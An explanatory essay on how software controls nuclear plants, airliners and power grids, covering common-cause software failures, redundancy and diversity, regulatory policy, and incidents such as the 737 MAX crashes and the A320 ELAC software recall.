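# Software control of critical infrastructure: what outages show, and what putting one AI system in charge would change

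## How software runs power plants, aircraft and grids

Critical infrastructure is the equipment and services that a society cannot go without for long, such as electricity, water, transport and payments. Software runs most of it. Programs read the instruments, make routine adjustments and, when something goes badly wrong, shut machinery down faster than a person could. The US standards agency NIST says in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that these control systems are used in all 16 sectors that the US government counts as critical.

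Much of this software came about because engineers added digital parts to existing machines, for example by replacing an engine's mechanical controls with a small computer. Nobody designed it all as one system, so it consists of a very large number of separate programs with many different owners, and most of the programs have a small job. Thousands of utilities and rural cooperatives together run the US electricity grid.

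### One measurement, from sensor to screen

In a power station, a sensor measures the water level in the boiler and sends the reading to a controller, often a rugged industrial computer called a programmable logic controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point. If the set point is 50% and the reading is 46%, the controller calculates how much further to open the water valve and sends that command to an actuator, here the motor that turns the valve. More water flows in, the level rises, and the sensor sends a new reading, which starts the cycle again. Engineers call this a closed loop because the result of each action feeds into the next one. According to NIST, such loops repeat at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

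The rule inside the controller is usually short. A very common one has three terms:

valve command = P × error + I × accumulated error + D × rate of change of error

The first term reacts to the present gap of 4 points. The second grows as long as a gap persists, so the level does not stay slightly too low permanently. The third reacts to how fast the gap is closing and keeps the valve from overshooting. An engineer chooses P, I and D, and these values fully determine how the program responds.

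A server in the control room also collects the same reading, a database stores it, and a display shows it to an operator, who can change the set point or take over the valve by hand. Where the equipment is far away, the server requests readings from each site at fixed intervals. NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples, and at the longer interval the display can be up to a minute out of date. Both the operator and the controller depend on the sensor for the water level. If the sensor sticks at 50%, the controller will leave the valve where it is while the boiler runs dry, and the display will still show a normal level.

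### Four layers

A control system is equipment and software that measure a process and adjust it to keep it near a target. The boiler loop is one example, and an autopilot that holds an aircraft at 35,000 feet is another. Control is one of four layers, which differ mainly in how fast they have to act.

Protection is the fastest kind of control. A protection system does nothing until a measurement crosses a limit, and then it forces the process into a safe state. On a power line, a relay measures the current and opens a breaker within a fraction of a second when the current gets too high. That leaves no time to consult an operator, and NIST notes that such devices mostly have their own local programming, so they can act without an instruction from the control centre.

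A relay can fail in two opposite ways. NERC's *Protection System Reliability*, a technical paper from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, calls them "no trip", when the relay stays shut but should open, and "overtrip", when it opens but should stay shut. A more sensitive setting makes a no trip less likely and an overtrip more likely. Overtrips can also do harm, because the power that a healthy line was carrying shifts onto the neighbouring lines. If that overloads them and they drop out too, the result is a cascade, a failure that spreads because each part that drops out overloads the next or sends it misleading signals.

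Supervisory systems, known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), sit above the control systems. They collect readings from scattered sites, display them on operators' screens and send commands back. In a rail control centre, for instance, the system can stop a train before it enters a flooded section, either automatically or on an operator's command.

Planning is the slowest layer and works hours or days ahead. An airline files a flight plan before the aircraft leaves, and a grid operator decides today which power stations should run tomorrow. Planning software sets the targets that the other layers work towards, but it doesn't move valves or rudders itself. An airline without a usable plan can't fly, even if its aircraft are sound.

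Targets flow down through these layers and measurements flow up. The lower layers can run alone for a while. If the control room's screens go dark, the boiler controller keeps holding its last set point. How long this works depends on what else is changing. NIST gives a hypothetical example of how a fault in a communications link could lead to a shortage of clean water. A grid's supervision system loses its microwave radio link. Without monitoring, a large generator goes offline and a substation loses power. The imbalance sets off a cascade of failures, and the blackout reaches refineries and water treatment works.

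### Spare units and shared faults

Redundancy, which means having more than one unit able to do the same job, is a long-standing defence against failure. US nuclear regulations require it in *Appendix A to Part 50*, which sets minimum design criteria for water-cooled reactors. No single failure may disable the protection system. Several failures that stem from one occurrence count as a single failure, so a flood that disables three pumps in the same room is one failure. The reactor must also have its own power supply on site, plus two physically independent circuits from the grid.

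Redundancy works well against random faults. If a bearing wears out in one pump, the second pump keeps running. Redundancy does much less against a common-cause failure, in which several redundant units fail from one shared cause. Software is especially exposed to such failures because a mistake in the code is in every copy from the day of installation, and the same unusual input can trigger it in all of them at once. Multiplying the small failure probabilities of the separate units therefore gives far too low an estimate of the chance that they all fail together. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994), written for the US nuclear regulator, already treated this as an important issue because reactor protection was coming to contain more software.

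The remedy is to build the redundant units differently, so that one flaw does not disable them all. Appendix A requires this diversity "to the extent practical" for protection systems. It also requires two independent means of controlling the nuclear reaction, based on different principles, only one of which uses control rods (which absorb the neutrons that sustain the reaction). Protection must also be separate from control, so that a failure in the control system leaves a working protection system. The protection system must protect the reactor even if the control system wrongly pulls out a rod.

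The appendix's introduction lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters for which the requirements are still incomplete. Outside the nuclear industry, the separation between safety and control systems is sometimes weaker. NIST reports that safety systems used to be physically and logically separate, while some modern products combine safety and control in a single device from a single vendor. It is useful for the safety and control functions to exchange information, but this also gives them more ways to fail together.

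### Systems that can stop and systems that cannot

A safe state is a condition that a system can enter and stay in without harm. For a nuclear reactor, that state is a safe shutdown. Inserting the control rods stops the chain reaction within seconds, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) classes a component as basic if the plant needs it to shut the reactor down and keep it safely shut down. A protection system must also default to the safe state when it fails. In many designs, electromagnets hold the rods up, so the rods drop into the core if the power is cut.

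A shut-down reactor is safe only if it is cooled. Its fuel keeps giving off heat, so Appendix A requires equipment to remove that heat and electricity to run the equipment. A flight that has not left yet is a simpler case, because the airline can hold it at the gate for as long as it likes and the result is a delay.

Once an aircraft has taken off, it cannot safely stop. It has to keep flying under control until it reaches a runway, so if a faulty computer is switched off, something else has to take over. The grid cannot safely stop either, because stopping it causes a blackout, the harm everyone is trying to avoid. Supply has to match demand from second to second. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow, the frequency of the alternating current falls, and protection systems start to disconnect equipment.

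Protecting one part of a system can also endanger the whole system. A generator that disconnects itself to protect its windings leaves the grid short of power. A reactor that shuts down stops supplying the grid, which may be powering the reactor's cooling pumps. Appendix A requires designers to make it unlikely that losing the reactor's output will cause the plant to lose power from the grid.

When software fails and there is no safe state to retreat to, the remaining option is manual fallback, the ability of people to run the system, perhaps more slowly, without the software. How good it is depends on the layer. A dispatcher can draw up a flight plan by hand, and US reactors must have equipment outside the control room from which staff can shut the plant down promptly. Nobody can stand in for a relay. NIST makes the general point that some processes need a speed and consistency that people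 cannot reliably supply, and that this is why the automatic controllers are there in the first place. (Manual fallback also assumes that the people are still in practice, which long reliance on automation can undermine.)

### Whether such systems must have accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems. He also argued that the usual engineering response of adding more alarms and safeguards can create new kinds of accident, because each addition makes the system more complicated.

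Two properties put a system in this class. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, which means that the process cannot be delayed, its steps have to happen in a fixed order, and there is little slack to absorb a mistake. Complexity lets small failures combine in unexpected ways, and tight coupling then spreads the problem before anyone has understood it.

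Perrow's main case was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where over half the reactor core melted in 1979. *Accidents, Normal*, his later encyclopedia entry on the theory, describes four failures that coincided. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by doing what they had learned to do. No one saw what was happening until a newcomer worked it out about two hours in.

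The theory covers fewer accidents than its reputation suggests. Perrow separates these "system accidents", which are rare, from the far more common accidents in which a component breaks or somebody makes an avoidable mistake. He puts the Chernobyl explosion, the Bhopal gas leak and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in the avoidable group. An outage, however large, therefore supports his theory only if small failures interacted in a way that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

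The optimistic reply came from researchers including Roberts, La Porte and Consolini, who studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work at speed with few disasters. Their examples were two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams. They attributed the low number of disasters to how the organisations behave: leaders rank safety alongside performance, staff study near misses, authority is both central and local, and there is plenty of redundancy.

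Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticised both camps. Against the optimists, they argue that the organisations in the studies were not complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. In their account, air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened its coupling. The sky is divided into sectors with limited handovers between them, and aircraft are kept far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time. The aircraft carriers were on peacetime exercises and could postpone flying in bad weather. The argument seems right for air traffic control, and Perrow's entry agrees that separation rules loosened that system. It is harder to believe for the electricity grid, which was also on the optimists' list. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied both theories to near misses in the US nuclear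 weapons system and, as Perrow reports, found the optimists' high-reliability theory inadequate. A later case study of air traffic control, *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World*, also reports a gap between that theory and practice.

Dulac and colleagues say that Perrow treats redundancy as the only tool engineers have. They accept his complaint that redundancy adds complexity and can itself cause accidents. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling between parts, and none of these has to add complexity. Perrow himself wanted risky systems abandoned, scaled back or redesigned along such lines, so the main disagreement is over whether owners will give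 up the efficiency that tight coupling provides, which Perrow doubted.

He also described a dilemma about who should be in charge of a system that is both tightly coupled and complex, and found no clear solution. Tight coupling requires central authority, because there is no time to confer and only the top of the organisation can see the whole system. But only the people close to the equipment can work out what an odd combination of small faults means, so complexity requires local authority, and an organisation can hardly have both at once.

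Conventional control software mostly avoids this dilemma because each program does one narrow task. The boiler controller handles one level and one valve, the relay compares one current with one limit, and a flight-planning program cannot open a breaker. Engineers can specify what each program should do and test it against that specification. A single AI controller, meaning one AI system with authority to act across many facilities or sectors, would take on many such tasks at once. None exists today. It might combine a view of the whole system with an understanding of the detail, which Perrow thought no organisation could do. It would also be a component shared by systems that can now fail separately.

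## Nuclear plants: digital protection and the fear of one shared software fault

The hard part of protecting a reactor is making sure the command to drop the control rods arrives when needed. For decades, analogue electronics and relays gave that command. When plants began to use computers instead, regulators worried that one programming mistake could disable every redundant unit at once.

### From a reading to a falling rod

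Sizewell B, a reactor on the east coast of England, has relied on computers for protection since it opened in the 1990s. Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* lists some of the quantities the system uses, including the flow of neutrons at different power levels, the power per metre of fuel and the positions of the control rods.

Suppose the pressure in a typical four-channel plant starts to climb. Four sensors measure it, and each feeds a separate channel with its own cables, power supply and computer. If the computer finds that the reading has passed a fixed limit, its channel votes for a shutdown. When two of the four channels vote for a shutdown, voting circuits cut the current to the control rods' electromagnets and the rods drop. Engineers call this a trip or a scram.

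The same system can start other safety equipment. According to EDF Energy, the protection system in the UK EPR, a newer design than Sizewell B, triggers the injection of water into the reactor's cooling circuit.

The two-out-of-four rule is a compromise between tripping without cause and failing to trip. If one vote were enough, any broken sensor could shut down the plant. If all four channels had to agree, a single dead channel could prevent a shutdown. With two out of four, staff can take one channel out for maintenance, and the other three can still trip the reactor if one of them has failed.

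### One fault in four channels

Analogue channels mostly fail one at a time, because their parts wear out or drift at different rates, but a programming mistake is in all four copies of the software. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation* (Dorman, 2022), NRC staff told the commissioners that digital equipment tends to combine more functions than analogue equipment did, which also makes shared failures more of a concern.

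A standard way to estimate the effect is the beta-factor model. Suppose that one channel fails to respond once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the reactor needs to trip. Since two votes are enough, the system fails only if at least three of the four channels fail. There are four ways to pick three channels, so if the channels failed independently, the chance would be about

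4 × (1/1,000)³ = 4 in a billion,

or one failure in 250 million demands.

The model then divides each channel's failures into a private part and a part that hits all the channels at once. The Greek letter β (beta) stands for the shared fraction. If β is 5%, the two contributions to system failure are:

- private failures: 4 × (0.95 × 1/1,000)³ ≈ 3.4 in a billion
- shared failures: 0.05 × 1/1,000 = 50 in a million

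The shared part is about 15,000 times larger, so the system's failure rate is almost equal to it. The table shows how that rate changes with β.

| Shared fraction of each channel's failures | How often the whole system fails to trip |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 250 million demands |
| 1% | Once in 100,000 demands |
| 5% | Once in 20,000 demands |
| 10% | Once in 10,000 demands |

At a β of 5%, four channels are only 20 times more reliable than one, and a fifth or sixth would add almost nothing. *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) reports the same limit at that plant, where shared failure rates, rather than random ones, limited the reliability that assessors could claim.

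The weak point of the model is β. Engineers can estimate it for pumps and valves from records of past failures, but they have much less evidence for software. If the program has a fault and all four copies receive the same input, they will all fail, so β for that kind of fault could be close to 100%. It could also be lower, since each channel has its own sensor and the readings differ slightly. Dorman writes that there is still too little experience to assign a reliable probability to shared digital failures. The 5% is therefore only an illustration.

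### How much testing can prove

If nobody can estimate the rate of shared faults from experience, the plant's owner could try to measure it by running the program through many simulated emergencies. The number of tests needed follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the program really does fail once in 10,000 demands. The chance that it nevertheless passes n tests in a row is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

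A program that fails on average once in 10,000 demands has about a 1% chance of passing 46,000 tests without a failure. So if a program passes that many, the tester can claim with 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands. At 95% confidence, about 30,000 tests are enough. To claim less than one failure in 100,000 demands, the tester would need ten times as many tests.

This is slow but possible. If each simulated emergency lasted an hour, 46,000 of them would take a little over five years on one test rig, or about six months on ten. Meeting the assumptions is harder than running that many tests. The tests have to be a random sample of the emergencies that the plant will face, and the fault may well show up in one that nobody thought to include. The tester also needs to know the right answer for every test. And if test 30,000 reveals a mistake, strictly speaking the count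 starts again, because the corrected program is a new program.

The approach doesn't work for much stricter reliability targets. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They also argued that combining several separately written programs doesn't avoid the problem, because experiments can't show that the programs fail independently at such low failure rates.

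### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, separate teams write the software for each channel from the same specification, and the channels then vote. If the versions fail independently, the vote will nearly always be right. Swedish State Railways used a form of this for signals around Gothenburg. Two programs ran side by side, and if they disagreed, the signals turned red.

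Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such versions fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it. The program decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 acceptance tests, a different set for each so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate program that others had already tested heavily.

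The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst gave a wrong result on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 130 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Certain parts of the problem were hard, and programmers got them wrong in similar ways without copying one another. Checking whether three points lie on a straight line means checking for an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. The programmer with the most experience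 of real-time software also made several mistakes that appeared in other versions.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programmers had followed a casual process, and that stricter development would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. They also cited a later NASA experiment with 20 programs, which used a method closer to the critics' recommendations and also found that the programs did not fail independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from a formal model that small changes in how programmers work would do little to prevent joint failures.

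People sometimes overgeneralize this result. The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and all solved the same problem. Diversity also helped. In the reply, the average program fails on 0.07% of inputs, while a majority vote among three programs fails on about 0.004%, roughly 17 times less often. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed several hundred times less often than a single program. In the beta-factor model, the separately written programs behaved as if β were about 6%. That is an improvement on four identical copies, but a designer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the system's safety.

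### Sizewell B's second system

According to the UK Parliament's record *Sizewell B*, an energy minister said in October 1991 that the Sizewell B reactor would have a primary protection system that ran on computers and a secondary one that did not. The nuclear inspectorate would not let the operator use the primary system's software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case, a documented argument that the equipment is safe enough.

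Suppose the computer system fails once in 20,000 demands and the simpler backup once in 1,000. If no shared cause can disable both, they fail together once in 20 million demands. Designers can reach that rate without proving that the software is nearly perfect, and a programming mistake can't spread to the backup because it runs no software.

The condition that nothing can disable both systems is still hard to meet. An earthquake can damage both, and so can a maintenance crew that makes the same error twice. An engineer who misunderstands how the reactor behaves could also choose the wrong limits for both. The 27 programs are a reason to take this last possibility seriously, because what people found difficult was the common element there too. A backup without software removes one important shared cause of failure, but the designer still has to look for the others.

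Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still favours hardware backups. In its review of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design, ONR judged that a hardware backup gave adequate diversity, although the company behind the design had found significant shortfalls in how the main digital platform was developed. ONR also commented favourably on a hardwired second protection system in its review of a small Rolls-Royce reactor. Regulators elsewhere agree that digital plants need some protection against shared faults, according to the Nuclear Plant Journal (2019), but they accept different ways of providing it.

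### Three failures around the reactor

Three well-known computer failures at US nuclear plants all started outside the protection system, in equipment that regulators consider less important to safety.

The earliest was at Davis-Besse in Ohio on 25 January 2003. The Slammer worm was spreading between servers that ran a Microsoft database program. The company's firewall blocked the port the worm used, but the worm came in through a consultant's separate data line, which entered the network behind the firewall. It then reached the plant's network and flooded it with traffic. According to the NRC (2003), operators lost the Safety Parameter Display System, which shows the most important readings on one screen, for 4 hours and 50 minutes. They lost the main plant computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes.

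Control and protection kept working, as did an analogue backup for the display, Information Security News reported. The plant also could not have had a reactor accident of the usual kind, because its owner had already shut it down in February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel cap over the reactor vessel, as CBS News noted. The worm existed only in the server's memory, so staff removed it by switching the server off. They then installed a patch that Microsoft had published six months earlier, which the plant's computer engineers hadn't known about. The NRC had also warned about connections that bypass firewalls, but the IT staff who dealt with that warning never told those engineers what they had done.

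On 19 August 2006, both recirculation pumps in unit 3 of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama stopped while the reactor was at 40% power. These pumps drive water through the core. Losing them suddenly can make the power of a boiling-water reactor unstable, so the operators shut the reactor down by hand, as the plant's procedures required. According to an NRC information notice (2007), they found that the controllers that set the speed of the two pumps had stopped responding, and so had the controller of a water purifier on the same network. Staff switched the pump controllers off and on again, reset them and restarted the pump drives.

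The cause was too much network traffic. Each device on that kind of network has to read every broadcast message, even one that concerns other equipment, and too many messages can slow a device down or lock it up. Tests at the plant confirmed that its network could carry enough traffic to slow or lock up the pump controllers. A spokesman for the plant's owner told The Register (2007) that the network linked a very large number of controllers and that the information "appears to be more than it could handle".

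Nobody has established where the flood of network traffic came from. *The Register* pointed to the water purifier's controller, but that controller's manufacturer thought the flood had probably caused it to fail. In a letter to Congress, the NRC (2007) said the source remained unknown but ruled out an outside attack, partly because the network had no outside connection. The owner disconnected the pump controllers before restarting the reactor and later put firewalls in front of them. The two pumps had separate controllers, but the separation didn't help because both depended on the same network and had the same weakness.

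On 7 March 2008 an engineer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia installed an update on a business computer that monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems. Krebs (2008) reported in the *Washington Post* that the update was supposed to synchronise the data on the two systems. When the business computer restarted, it also reset the data on the control system. The plant's safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the water that cools the fuel and shut down the reactor, which stayed offline for 48 hours.

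Both shutdowns ended in the safe state, and no protection system failed to act when the plant needed it in any of the three cases. This is good evidence for keeping protection separate from everything else. It is much weaker evidence about the risk that worries regulators most, a software mistake shared by all the protection channels, because none of the three failures involved one. The failures do show that equipment can fail together without a common bug in its protection software. They spread through a shared network at Browns Ferry and through a data link at Hatch that engineers had probably considered harmless.

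### What the US regulator asks for

The NRC set its policy on shared digital failures in 1993. As Dorman describes it, an applicant had to assume such a failure during each accident in the plant's safety analysis and work out what would happen. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse backup to perform the same function or an adequate substitute. The backup could be of a lower grade than the main system, but it had to be unlikely to fail from the same cause.

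Dorman proposed in 2022 to keep this route and add a second one. The commissioners issued their decision in May 2023 as the NRC's *SRM-SECY-22-0076*. The approved text, the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, lets applicants use the older method, a risk-based approach, or both. Under the risk-based approach, an applicant may be able to omit an automatic backup by showing that a shared failure would add little to the risk of a serious accident, or that other measures prevent the failure or limit its effects well enough.

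Because the value of β is unknown, the analyst doing the risk calculation assumes a deliberately high rate of shared failure and calculates how much more likely damage to the reactor core becomes. If the increase is small even then, the true rate doesn't matter much. For the most important safety equipment, however, Dorman's paper rules out using a calculation to argue that good design methods have made shared failure improbable. The NRC's staff don't think anyone can calculate this reliably yet.

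The proposal also kept a requirement for displays and manual controls in the main control room that don't depend on the digital system. Operators must be able to use them to stop the chain reaction, remove heat from the core, keep enough coolant in the reactor, seal the containment building, and keep it intact. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, wanted this requirement to depend on risk as well. The staff refused, because without such controls a shared failure would leave operators unable to do these things by hand. They allowed owners to request exceptions case by case. An AI controller in charge of a plant would raise the same issue, since a manual fallback is of little use if its screens and switches work only through the failed system.

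Reviewers apply the policy using a guidance document, Branch Technical Position 7-19. Revision 9, which the NRC (2024) issued in May 2024, tells them to consider how the whole plant would respond to a shared failure as well as how the digital equipment performs.

### Whether the rules kept out safer equipment

The NRC received its first applications for digital protection in the 1970s, but upgrades at existing US plants have gone slowly. In August 2021 the NRC approved a digital upgrade at Waterford 3 in Louisiana, for the system that calculates how close the reactor core is to its limits, while other owners were still in pre-application talks. The newest large US reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, had digital protection from the start, so they didn't have to replace old equipment.

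The industry blames the rules for part of the delay in adopting digital equipment, and argues that the delay reduces safety. Digital equipment is more accurate and can record and display far more about the state of the plant. Shorthill, Chen and Lawrence (2022), in *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, identify the fear of shared software failures and the slow licensing process as barriers to using digital equipment. Zhang, Bao and colleagues, in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, expect upgrades to benefit existing reactors greatly, and also describe shared software failure as an obstacle to approval.

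NEI's *Digital Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations* (2022) adds that asking for a diverse backup only when the new equipment is digital makes it easier to keep an old system than to install a better one. It argues that analogue systems can suffer shared failures too, and that owners have traditionally dealt with them through quality assurance, testing and maintenance. NEI also criticised the draft of Revision 9, calling its method for ranking equipment by importance confusing and at odds with other industry practice. The NRC agreed that the draft used terms inconsistently but refused to narrow the draft's scope as far as NEI wanted.

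The objection has some merit, and the NRC's staff concede part of it. Dorman's paper says that digital technologies increase reliability and provide safety benefits. If that is right, every year of delay forgoes some of those benefits, even though the loss never appears in an accident report. But the complaint about unequal treatment is less convincing, because testing and maintenance catch worn parts much better than they catch a design mistake that all four channels share. Zhang and colleagues point out that most redundant designs use similar digital platforms or software, and β could be high in such designs. Whether the old policy reduced safety overall depends on how often such shared mistakes would have disabled a reactor's protection, and the NRC's staff say that nobody has enough experience to estimate that reliably. The 2023 policy is a reasonable response to this uncertainty. It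 drops the automatic backup where a shared failure would do little harm and keeps it where the failure would be serious and the owner can't show that other measures are enough.

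## Airliners: flight computers, the 737 MAX and the A320 software recall

An airliner cannot shut down in flight as a reactor can, so when part of its flight software fails, simpler software takes over. After that, safety depends on the pilots.

### From the sidestick to the elevator

In older airliners, cables and hydraulics link the pilot's control column to the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the elevators. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls.

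When an A320 pilot pulls the sidestick partway back, the computers treat this as a demand for a certain acceleration, say 1.3 g, where 1 g is what a passenger feels in level flight. They calculate an elevator angle and command it. Sensors then measure the acceleration, and the computers adjust the angle until the measurement matches the demand. This is the same kind of closed loop as in the boiler, except that the pilot supplies the set point.

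The computers also enforce limits. Even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back, the aircraft will not exceed 2.5 g or the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) at which the wing would stall, losing much of its lift. Such a limit can counteract the pilot's commands at a bad moment. According to US investigators quoted by the International Federation of Airworthiness, just before a Praetor 500 business jet touched down and crashed, the copilot pulled fully back and the system moved the elevator 5.5 degrees in the nose-down direction.

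Two engineers at Aerospatiale, Airbus's French partner, described how the A320 guards against faults in its flight computers (Brière and Traverse, 1993). Two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, normally control the elevators and the ailerons (the surfaces on the wings that roll the aircraft). Three computers of a different make, with different processors, can take over the elevators. Each computer has a command half and a monitoring half that run separately written programs. If the two halves' outputs differ for too long, another computer takes over.

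This only works if the two halves can't fail together. On a Dassault Falcon 7X in 2011, a single soldering fault caused undetected failures in both the control system and its monitor, and a control surface moved to a position nobody had commanded. France's accident investigation bureau (BEA) noted in *Serious incident to a Dassault Falcon 7X registered HB-JFN* that certification specifications did not explicitly require the two to be independent.

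The A320's computers follow sets of rules that Airbus calls control laws. When sensor data are doubtful, the computers switch to a simpler law, and each simpler law needs less data but more skill from the pilot. Normal law has all the limits. Alternate law drops several of them, including the one that prevents a stall. In direct law, the angle of the stick sets the angle of the elevator.

The computers can also fail to detect bad data. In November 2014 two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at similar readings during the climb out of Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor's correct reading because it disagreed with the other two, and the stall protection pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The pilots held it level by pulling back on the stick, then switched off one air data unit, which put the aircraft into alternate law and removed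 the protection.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 is an older design and still relies mostly on cables and hydraulics. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward. At a high angle of attack these engines produce lift, so pilots needed less force to pull the nose up than certification rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack was high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface of the tail, to push the nose down.

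Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees, a movement that took a little over nine seconds. The pilot could stop MCAS with the trim switch on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

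On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's final accident report (2019) describes how MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the captain kept trimming it back up. He then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed less, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft the day before. The crew that day, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta, but their maintenance log entry left out important details.

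Neither crew knew that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual and training with the approval of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS command within seconds and treat it like any other runaway trim. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. A real sensor failure also shook the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the pilots had to sort out several apparent problems at once.

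The Indonesian report concludes that, given these assumptions, reliance on one sensor met the certification requirements. MCAS therefore followed a specification that was itself wrong. Running the 46,000 simulated emergencies described for reactors would have revealed little, because testers would have judged the results against that same specification. The investigators also named other contributing causes, including a repair shop's miscalibration of the sensor, poor maintenance records and weak coordination between the two pilots.

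Within ten days, Boeing and the FAA told airlines to respond to such an event by switching off the electric trim. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 just after take-off, and the crew switched off the electric trim. But the engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. The electric trim came back on, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and all 157 people on board died. The two crashes killed 346 people in total.

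Investigators disagree about how much the second crew could have done. Ethiopia's final report (2022) attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS started the emergency, but objected that the report said too little about the pilots' actions. It said they could have recovered by reducing thrust and using the electric trim before switching it off. Even if the NTSB is right, the design's safety depended on pilots doing several things correctly within seconds in a confusing situation.

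Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months in the United States and longer in some other countries. The revised MCAS compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. Pilots must now train on it in a simulator. The Bilbao incident suggests that adding sensors would not have been enough on its own, since two sensors can be wrong together. The limit on how much MCAS can do protects the aircraft even when both sensors are wrong.

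### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 JetBlue flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down without a command while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The NTSB's preliminary report, reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), puts the loss of height at about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. (An account that circulated among safety engineers had the aircraft falling 14,500 feet in five minutes, which was probably the descent towards Tampa.)

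The pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to the other, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. JetBlue traced the fault to the second ELAC and replaced it (AeroInside, *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*).

Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A particle that hits a chip can flip a stored 0 to a 1. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that engineers have long known about this and have standard defences. Memory can correct its own errors, redundant channels can outvote a corrupted one, and programs can keep three copies of important values, as the A380's landing gear software does. Airbus's alert to airlines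 linked the weakness to version L104 of the ELAC software. The previous version, L103+, did not have it.

Nobody outside the investigation knows why the update made the computer more vulnerable. Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that the other channels did not check and the software did not protect well enough. Thales, which makes the computer, denied responsibility for the software concerned, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers.

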